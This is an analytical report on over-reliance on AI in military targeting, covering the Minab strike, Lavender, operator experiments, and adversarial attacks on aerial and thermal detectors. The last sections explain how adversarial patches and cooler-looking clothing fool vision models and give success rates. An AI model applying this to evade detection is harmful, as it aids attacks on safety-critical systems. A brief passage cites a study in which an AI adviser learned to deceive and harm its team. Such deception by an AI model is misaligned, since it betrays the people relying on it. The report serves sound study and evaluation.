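On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

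The best-supported part of the story is that the intelligence was out of date. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was responsible for the strike. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Iranian military base, and intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency still showed it as part of the base. The newspaper's own analysis of geospatial data found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, so the record was roughly a decade old. According to CNN's sources, cited in Air Force Times, Central Command used that intelligence to create the strike coordinates.

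The Los Angeles Times found that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that its databases were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. The shortage of people skilled at checking targets therefore began before Maven could have caused it.

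#### What Maven did

The role of Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, in the school strike remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on every strike. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, has said he believes a human made the final decision. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed humans rather than AI.

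"Maven recommended it" and "a human decided" could both be true. Maven could have recommended the site because of a wrong database entry, and a person could then have approved it. Even then, it would be unclear how carefully the person checked. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by late October.

Bloomberg's investigation also cited officials involved in that inquiry, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, but its headline goes further than they do. If the officials are right, over-reliance made it less likely that anyone would catch the error, but the error was in the database. The role of a language model is even less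 certain. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) reports that tools like Anthropic's Claude sifted data to flag possible targets during the war, while Forecast International doubts accounts of Claude's part in the targeting system.

How long anyone spent reviewing the school is not public. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. Planners can review targets before a war starts, and many teams can work at once, so this rate is not a measure of how long each review took. Even so, more than 1,000 separate reviews had to go right. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

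Air Force Times cites a 2024 report that Maven was about 60% accurate at recognising objects in images, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and while they may bear on how far commanders should have trusted Maven in general, they explain little about Minab. Software that read the database perfectly would still have listed the site as military. A human reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against the same database would have found that the two agreed, and might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

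#### How the military changed Maven

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

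The changes address the right problem because they add a comparison between the official record and other evidence. If the new sources had included a recent map or the school's web page, the comparison might have raised an alarm about Minab. But Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, and some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could cause another such strike.

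The new flags could also lead to omission errors if analysts check unflagged targets less than before. Whether the changes reduce errors overall depends on how many bad records Maven catches and how much human checking it replaces, and no published test measures either. An enemy can also plant false information in open sources in the hope that Maven will use it.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel's army had used an AI system named Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. As Keating recounts, the outlet described personnel who served as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each name. The outlet's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, also said the army had let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining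 the underlying intelligence.

The Israeli army disputed this account when it appeared. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. That statement and the officers' account could both be accurate, because the officers described what people did, not what the rules required. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would do much to settle the matter, but the army has not released any.

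If the reported figures are right, a list of 1,000 names contains up to 100 mistakes. If reviewers catch none of them, human review would slow the process slightly without making it more accurate. The 10% error rate is uncertain, because it depends on who counts as a militant and on how the army chose the names it checked.

Jovchevski and colleagues dispute some writers' description of Lavender as a case of automation bias. They argue that if operators did not have enough time to verify a name, or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths were due to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. The distinction changes who has to act, because better training can help an analyst who neglects evidence but does little for one whose commander allows a few seconds per name.

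### Bias, bad data, bad design and orders

One way to separate these causes is to ask whether the outcome of each case would have changed if the operator's trust had matched the system's real accuracy.

| Case | Would calibrated trust have helped? | Problems the operator could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Perhaps, if the crew had held fire a little longer | Overly broad classification rules, missing communications equipment, automatic mode as the default |
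| Vincennes, 1988 | Only if the crew also read the display correctly | A fight in progress and warnings of an attack |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes for the analyst, probably not for the report's readers | A report format that made the finding look routine |
| Minab, 2026 | Unknown while the inquiry is unpublished | An outdated database, unconnected records, too few skilled staff |
| Lavender | Not in a few seconds per name, if the reports are right | Reported permission to skip checks |

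The analyst's failure to check the chatbot is the clearest case of operator bias. The other cases involve it at most in part, so they are better evidence that organisations over-rely on systems than that operators are gullible, which they are commonly used to prove. When the US Army made automatic engagement the default, it decided how far to depend on the Patriot's classifications before any crew saw a track. A soldier who then followed the guidance was not necessarily biased, but the Army may still have depended on the software more than its accuracy warranted.

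The remedies also differ. Bad data requires someone with the authority and time to correct the record, and poor design requires changes to the software or display. Making operators more suspicious fixes neither problem, and it can do harm when the machine's information is correct, as it was on the Vincennes.

### What case reports leave out

Accident reports cannot establish an error rate, because some errors may never become public. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. One notorious mistake among them is consistent with an error rate of 1 in 13,000, but also with a rate of 1 in 100, which would mean about 130 wrong targets, most of them unknown to the public. The Minab strike drew attention because so many children died.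 The same database error might never have become public if it had led to a strike on an empty warehouse.

Collecting more cases does not by itself show how common over-reliance is. Kahn and colleagues report that US road-safety regulators examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance features and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. This is strong evidence that drivers over-rely on the features. But working out how often they do so, or whether the features make driving more dangerous overall, would also require data on how far people drove with them and how often they crashed without them.

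Accident reports also leave out the cases in which reliance prevented an error. Nobody opens an inquiry when a Patriot crew trusts a correct warning and destroys a real missile, or when Maven flags a school that a tired analyst would have overlooked. The best-known success stories are about people who doubted a machine. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that an apparent American missile launch was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. He was right, but if the missiles had been real, the same decision would have looked like a fatal case of algorithm aversion. Investigators know the outcome, which makes the correct choice seem more obvious than it was to the people involved.

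Comparing many strikes before and after a system's introduction is a better approach than collecting accounts of disasters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, made this comparison for early uses of Maven in Somalia. It found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against claims that such software makes strikes more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, which could have raised civilian deaths even without AI.

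The lack of a known attack in these five cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Investigators mostly look for mistakes, and an operator who followed false advice looks much the same afterwards whether the advice was false by accident or because an enemy planted it. The British board could trace the Tornado's misclassification to a written rule, but a neural network has no such rule to inspect, so investigators would need the original sensor data and an untampered copy of the model to tell a deception from an ordinary error.

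## Experiments on operators: how often they follow wrong advice

Experiments can provide error rates that accident reports lack, because researchers decide when the machine's advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it.

Few experiments on automation bias have used military personnel. Those that have are recent, and their results differ, partly because they measured different things.

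### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* provides the most direct count. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey of nine countries, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had been to university, so that the two groups would be similar in age and education.

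Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with immediate feedback and no time limit. In ten test rounds, they then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing. Every kind of adviser was right about half the time because the researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice at random.

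The researchers measured automation bias using only AI advice from the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), while participants from the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

### What the percentages count

The paper also gives a second pair of figures, 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about twice as high as the first pair because they count only rounds with wrong advice. They come from a statistical model of 870 such rounds that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The adjustments make little difference. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong advice, the unadjusted figure for the cadets would be 20 out of 258, or 7.8%.

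The higher pair of figures is the better measure of how often people follow AI when it is wrong. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

Even the higher figures understate how persuasive the advice was, because wrong advice can only change an answer that was right to begin with, and many people started with a wrong one. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If their initial answers were as accurate in the test rounds, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about 10% of their right answers and the public about 35%.

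The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The figures do not support that conclusion, because they appear to count everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, including people whose first answer was already right. If half of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, the 229 "rejections" would make up 89% of those rounds. Since the cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, most of the 229 must have been cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A rough calculation suggests that the cadets turned down about half of the corrections they needed, but small changes in the assumptions change that figure a lot.

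Rejecting the AI's corrections wasn't necessarily a mistake either. An adviser that is right half the time is no use to someone who is right 77% of the time, so a cadet with perfectly calibrated trust would have ignored it.

### Whether training explains the gap

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the result as evidence that training works. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. But the researchers did not test cadets before and after the training or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and the cadets differed from the public in other ways.

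The public answered in 2022, but the cadets answered in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The paper argues that this difference doesn't matter, because recognising aircraft does not depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is fair for the task itself, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may well have changed in three years. Repeating the public survey now would show whether it has.

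The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. But five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not fully account for it. Skilled people also start with more right answers that wrong advice could change, but they hold on to them more firmly, and these two effects could cancel out.

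The model gives some evidence against AI education as the explanation, because it shows no link between people's background in AI and how often they followed wrong advice. The cause could instead be general military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or greater effort by the cadets, who volunteered from a compulsory course and earned a small amount of course credit.

The paper says it cannot prove that training caused the gap. Michael Horowitz, one of its three researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the result suggests such training "could be effective", but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

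One result does fit what West Point tries to teach. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is a good habit in ordinary service, where testing is usually evidence of accuracy. In the experiment, however, both kinds of adviser were right equally often. Past testing would also be a poor guide to the accuracy of a system that an enemy had altered after its tests.

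The experiment did not measure omission errors, because it had no rounds in which the AI failed to flag something and participants had to notice it themselves. It also made everyone answer before seeing the advice, which is a safeguard against over-reliance. Operators who see the AI's label from the start might follow wrong advice more often than these cadets did.

### A little knowledge of AI

The public data came from a larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Its main finding is that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more.

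Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, people who know a little about AI have learned enough to be impressed by it but not enough to recognize where it fails.

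These figures count every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they do not measure over-reliance. Someone who changes answers more often may also be accepting more good advice. A separate, more informative result is that among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. In this group, changed answers were right about half the time for people with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

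Few people were at the top of the scale, too. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the 16% figure relies heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to everyone else. Background explained very little of the variation in who changed their answers. Skill did matter in this larger sample, unlike in the West Point comparison. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

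The finding raises the possibility that a short introductory course would make over-reliance worse among military personnel before further training made it better. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this, because they compared different people at one time. It is also hard to check against the West Point results, because the model used there tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

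### Whether to shoot

In the aircraft task, the advice arrived in a separate message, but many military systems put the AI's label directly on the picture. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such labels on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy.

Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared and produced a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. The trainees either clicked a mouse to shoot or held fire. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. In the first round, 54 trainees watched clear footage and the labels had no effect. The researchers suspected the footage was too easy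 to interpret, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees.

The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. With clear footage, trainees made the right decision in 78.6% of clips with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong labels. With blurred footage, they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2%, against 69.4% with correct ones, but that difference is almost certainly due to chance.

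The trainees may still have followed some bad advice. If they had followed wrong labels as often as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, their score would have fallen by about 8 percentage points, a drop that a study of this size could easily have missed. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

Ignoring the labels also led to mistakes. When a person in military clothing held a rifle in clear footage, the trainees made the right decision an estimated 94% of the time. When the person held an unusually shaped camera instead, the figure fell to 32%, so most trainees shot someone who was unarmed. Correct labels hardly helped. The trainees relied on their own judgment of the footage, and most felt confident even when they were wrong.

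Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. That was a reasonable reaction, since half of the labels were wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time. They also want more time pressure, because some trainees found the clips slow and felt no urgency.

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes the largest experiment on military personnel, which tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

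Participants in this study approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa and one of the researchers, says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but also calls it a single study with clear limitations.

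The finding is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers trust a machine more than a person. It is weaker evidence about whether they trust the machine too much. Suppose that only half of the proposed strikes were justified, and that participants approved 80% of those proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by AI. They would show algorithm aversion by this measure, yet they would still be approving many unjustified strikes that the AI proposed. Measuring over-reliance requires counting how often people approve a target that the AI got wrong.

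The experiment's result and +972 Magazine's account of Israeli officers approving Lavender's names within seconds could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. People who doubt an AI when they have time to think may still approve its targets when their commanders expect them to. *What is Human in Judgment?*, however, says early reports like the magazine's are probably incorrect, and attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

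In the same experiment, explaining the AI's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to "more thoughtful evaluations". This should improve decisions if people become more likely both to approve correct targets and to reject wrong ones, but if they only become more likely to approve targets, over-reliance replaces algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that the most effective designs get people to check the AI's output themselves, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

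### Pilots with several jobs at once

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who had flown nearly 2,200 hours on average. The aviators monitored aircraft systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to an automatic system, which also offered to take over when their performance dropped. The system was 90% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 70% reliable in the other two.

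The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, even though it failed three times as often. The researchers suggest that both levels seemed good enough to the aviators. That may have been sensible, because those who used the automation more also scored higher. The result is tentative, because seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest difference and because the less reliable system mainly reacted more slowly and less precisely, which is hard to notice in five minutes. If larger studies confirm the result, it would mean that an attacker could make a system considerably less accurate before crews began to use it less.

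Questionnaires about trust may be a poor guide to how much people use automation. In this study, neither the aviators' stated trust in automation in general nor their stated trust in this system after each trial predicted how much they used it. The task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators switched on the automation themselves in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. They were more likely to accept the system's offers of help when their workload was higher, and they left the automation on for longer when they had chosen it themselves.

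Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers said they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. Surveys of this kind help predict which systems senior officers will support, but they are poor evidence of how far those officers would rely on a system during a crisis.

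### When an automated pilot fails silently

A simulator study at the Georgia Institute of Technology comes closest to measuring omission errors. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 civilians each act as an intelligence analyst searching a coastline for armed ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. The basic version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to steer it away from enemy ships. A more advanced version avoided the ships' weapons by itself.

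The advanced version reduced damage to the aircraft, especially when there were many ships. Occasionally, though, its avoidance software could not find a safe route, and the system kept flying the aircraft into range of enemy weapons without giving a warning. Some participants did not take over in time, which the researchers describe as over-reliance. Eye-tracking showed that participants looked at their control station as much with the advanced version as with the basic one, so looking away does not explain the missed failures. This fits the theory that people miss failures because other tasks occupy their attention.

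The study also reports that participants knew less about their surroundings with the advanced version. Under a high workload, 70.3% answered a question about the situation correctly with the basic version and 44.4% with the advanced one. This is weak evidence, because the two questions were different. One asked how many red targets had appeared. The other asked which part of the search area had the fewest ships, and may have been harder.

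After a failure, participants said they trusted the automated pilot less. Most also said they would not trust it to fly close to enemy ships in real life, yet some had let it do so in the simulator. This is another sign that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. The obvious remedy is for the software to warn the operator when it cannot find a safe route, but the study did not test this.

### Differences between people and between tasks

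Four of these studies used a machine that made known errors or failed outright, so their results are easiest to compare.

| Study | Participants | How often the machine was wrong | What else participants had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 US cadets | Half the time | Nothing | Followed wrong advice 8% of the time |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 702 young adults from nine countries | Half the time | Nothing | Followed wrong advice 18% of the time |
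| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Half of the labels | Nothing | No detectable effect of labels |
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 US Army aviators | 10% or 30% of the time | Four tasks at once | Used it equally at both levels |
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | 28 civilians | Rarely | Finding and classifying ships | Some missed silent failures |

The cadets and trainee officers resisted bad advice fairly well, but they had only one thing to look at and a machine that was wrong half the time. The signs of over-reliance among busy participants come from experiments in which the machine was usually right. Military status alone does not explain this pattern. The experienced aviators did not adjust their use of the automation to its reliability, at least within the range tested.

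The armed forces want systems that are usually right, but *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8% is therefore a poor estimate for a targeting system that is right 95% of the time, and the true rate is probably higher.

People also differ. In the West Point comparison, both groups did the same task, and the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. To separate the effects of people and task, researchers would need to give cadets, experienced operators and civilians the same system, one that is right nearly all the time, and run enough trials for them to get used to it. None of the studies in the table did this.

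### Operators under attack

No published experiment appears to have measured how serving military operators behave while someone deliberately attacks their AI. In the experiments on cadets and trainee officers, researchers decided in advance which advice would be wrong and did not try to exploit participants' weaknesses. In the flight simulator experiments, the errors were malfunctions rather than attacks.

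The closest evidence comes from research on human-AI teams in general. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI adviser that had learned to harm its team worsened the team's performance, and people began to distrust it only after it had done significant damage. Users may abandon a system that visibly fails, as Fan and colleagues argue, but this study suggests they may do so too late.

An attack would probably mislead military operators more often than the random errors in the West Point study misled its participants. The researchers counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones they had completely hidden one of the three identifying features and participants could not check the advice. An attacker would have good reason to choose cases like the harder ones. An experiment could test this with the same aircraft task by giving participants a long run of correct advice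 and then letting an opponent choose when to give wrong advice.

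## Attack experiments on AI that reads cameras and radar

An attacker who wants a crew to act on wrong advice must first get the AI to produce it. Many researchers have caused errors in models that find vehicles and people in camera images, and fewer have done so in models that read radar images or radio signals. Most attacks work well when researchers edit stored images on a computer. Only a few teams have tested printed patterns on vehicles photographed from above, and their results conflict.

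### Why a small change can flip the answer

An image-recognition model turns an image into a score for each thing the image might contain. The simplest version multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. If an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing one pixel's brightness by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.0001. Nobody would notice a change that small, even if it were made to every pixel. Random changes to all the pixels mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change move the total in the same direction, which moves it by 1, a hundred times as far.

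Real neural networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes enough like this sum that the same thing happens. Ordinary testing rarely reveals the weakness because camera noise is random and almost never lines up in the harmful direction.

Someone who can only place objects in a scene cannot adjust every pixel. An adversarial patch compensates with strong changes in a small area. It also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker looks for a pattern that works on average. If *p* is the pattern, *v* is one view of the scene, and *s*(*p*, *v*) is the detector's confidence that it sees a vehicle, the attacker's aim is to

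minimise, over all patterns *p*, the average of *s*(*p*, *v*) over the views *v*.

An attacker with only black-box access can design the pattern on a different model and hope that it also fools the target.

An attack pattern is much weaker when it has to work on many vehicles and views than when it is designed for a single image. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested both kinds on a model that labels every pixel of an image, using 24 simulated aerial views. A pattern designed for a single image made the model lose 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. One pattern meant for every vehicle and view made it lose 6.5%, and a printable version only 3.0%. An attacker who prepares a decal before the aircraft arrives cannot know exactly what image its camera will take, so the lower figures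 are the relevant ones.

### Patches on cars

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a model that finds cars in overhead images. They had full knowledge of the model, a version of the old detector YOLOv3. They inserted patches into stored images. Strips placed around a car cut the detector's confidence score by 85.5% on average, and a patch on the roof cut it by 72.6%. Random patterns of the same shapes cut it by 20.7% and 29.1%, respectively.

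The optimised patterns look less effective on a more practical measure, mean average precision, which reflects both how many cars the detector finds and how many of its detections are right. The optimised strips lowered it from 56.2% to 7.5%, but random strips lowered it to 27.3%. With the roof patch, a random pattern accounted for 36 of the 50 percentage points lost. On this measure, more than half of the loss in each case came from adding any pattern at all, although Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns.

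Once printed, the roof patches worked better than the strips, reversing the earlier order. On a side street, the roof patches cut the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by 57% for one car and 25% for another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips have to line up precisely with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. The printed results had already been published. All eleven scores and the video frame totals are identical to those in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which the newer paper's table cites, so the two papers count as one physical experiment.

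In that experiment, Du and colleagues put patches on or around three cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and from a drone 60 m above a car park. They had designed the patches using earlier images of the same two places, which an attacker may not have. They reported no comparison with a printed random pattern, so it is unclear how much any large sheet of coloured paper would have lowered the scores.

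The digital tests allow a rough comparison. On the side street, a random roof patch lowered the score by 29%, far less than the printed patches did. In the car park, a random patch lowered it by 51%, while two of the three printed patches lowered it by 49% and 25%. The evidence that the optimised pattern still worked when printed is therefore fairly good for the side street but weak for the car park.

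A lower score also doesn't necessarily hide a car. If the detector reports everything that scores at least 0.5, it still reports a car that normally scores 0.9 after a 25% cut, which leaves the score at about 0.68, but not after a 66% cut.

To make the comparison fairer, Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours a particular printer could reproduce and limited one set of patterns to those. They tested the patterns as decals on eleven models, using simulated aerial images, and compared them with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against the four object detectors, the optimised decals hid between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles that the detectors had found without a decal, compared with 1.1% to 4.9% for the ordinary decal. Simply placing an object on the vehicle accounted for about a third to nine-tenths of the effect, depending on the detector and the colours.

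The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, which were photographed close up to imitate the view of a full-size vehicle from the air. In all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal.

The decals could still work some of the time, despite the 21 failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹, which equals 5% when *p* is 13.3%. That is the study's upper bound, and it does not exclude the 12.1% success rate found in the simulation for views from almost directly overhead. The bound may be too low, because the calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent when they came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always succeed or fail together, the bound rises to about 35%.

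Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a clear answer would require about 100 pairs, and they warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. Their result does not confirm or contradict the success on the side street.

### Why the results disagree

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the most complete failure of an attack. Researchers from RAND and Georgetown University drove a Jeep with a patch on its roof around a desert property while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). They also laid patches on the ground along the route. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although patches they inserted digitally into the desert images did work. They concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated".

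The most likely reason for the failure is the patches' size in the image. In a digital test, shrinking the patch or the image around it to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect completely. The patches probably shrank much more in the desert. They were designed to be 160 or 320 pixels wide, but with the field of view that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a 1.2 m patch filmed from 400 feet would be only about 11 pixels wide. Hartnett and colleagues designed just one patch to tolerate changes in size, and only between half and double the original. Their experiment is good evidence that a patch made for one scale fails at another, but weaker evidence about how a patch made for the right scale would perform.

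Height has the same effect, because a higher camera records the patch with fewer pixels and less fine detail. In simulated views from nearly overhead, Shrestha and colleagues' success rate against one pixel-labelling model fell from 69.1% at 19 to 30 m to 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. Their only physical success, which they excluded from the 21 pairs, came at a simulated height below that range. Aircraft above 60 m may still be vulnerable, because a zoom lens can give a distant patch as many pixels as a wide lens gives a nearby one. Pixels on the target would therefore be a better measure for comparing studies than aircraft height.

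The decal's success rate against the same model also depended on the viewing angle. It was 28.9% when the camera looked within 10 degrees of straight down and zero beyond 60 degrees. A drone circling a vehicle would therefore see it from some angles at which the decal fails.

Printing is a less certain explanation. The colours the printer could reproduce were about 46% less vivid than the palette the researchers had assumed. Limiting the pattern to those colours clearly strengthened the attack on three pixel-labelling models, but weakened it on two of the four detectors. Stricter limits on the decal's appearance weakened the attack more. With a smaller decal, the full set of limits cut success against one model from 4.2% to 0.1%.

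Knowing the model is not enough for an attack to succeed. Hartnett and colleagues had full access to the models they attacked and still failed, whereas Du and colleagues, who succeeded, knew both the model and the place. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the detector whose inner workings they used to design the attack was no easier to fool than one they had not used, but both were fooled so rarely that the comparison reveals little.

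| Physical test | What the camera filmed | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, repeated in Woo and Lee | Cars from about 40 m and 60 m | The model and the place | Confidence scores fell by 25% to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | A Jeep, mostly from about 120 m | The model but not the place | No frame in which a patch worked |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Model vehicles at simulated heights of about 21 to 49 m | The model | No success in 21 pairs of photographs |

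The tests also define success differently. Du and colleagues count a lower confidence score as success, while Shrestha and colleagues require the detector to fail to detect the vehicle. The patches in the desert were meant to make the detector report false objects at the patches and miss objects nearby.

Shrestha and colleagues cite the desert test and Woo and Lee as independent evidence that attacks weaken when they move from digital images to the physical world. The desert test supports this, but Woo and Lee conclude that patches remain effective after printing, and their physical results come from the 2021 experiment. The tests suggest that a printed patch can work at low height against a known model in a known place. They do not establish how often one would work against an aircraft whose height, camera and software the attacker has to guess.

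### Infrared cameras

The physical evidence is stronger for infrared cameras, but it comes from tests on people rather than vehicles. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made clothing that looks ordinary to the eye but has areas that appear cooler in an infrared image. Against YOLOv9, a much newer detector than YOLOv3, it hid the wearer 80.1% of the time indoors and 76.9% outdoors. Clothing with the cooler-looking areas placed at random hid the wearer 26.5% and 23.0% of the time. Choosing where to place these areas therefore raised the success rate by about 54 percentage points in both settings, a much clearer effect than in any of the tests on vehicles.

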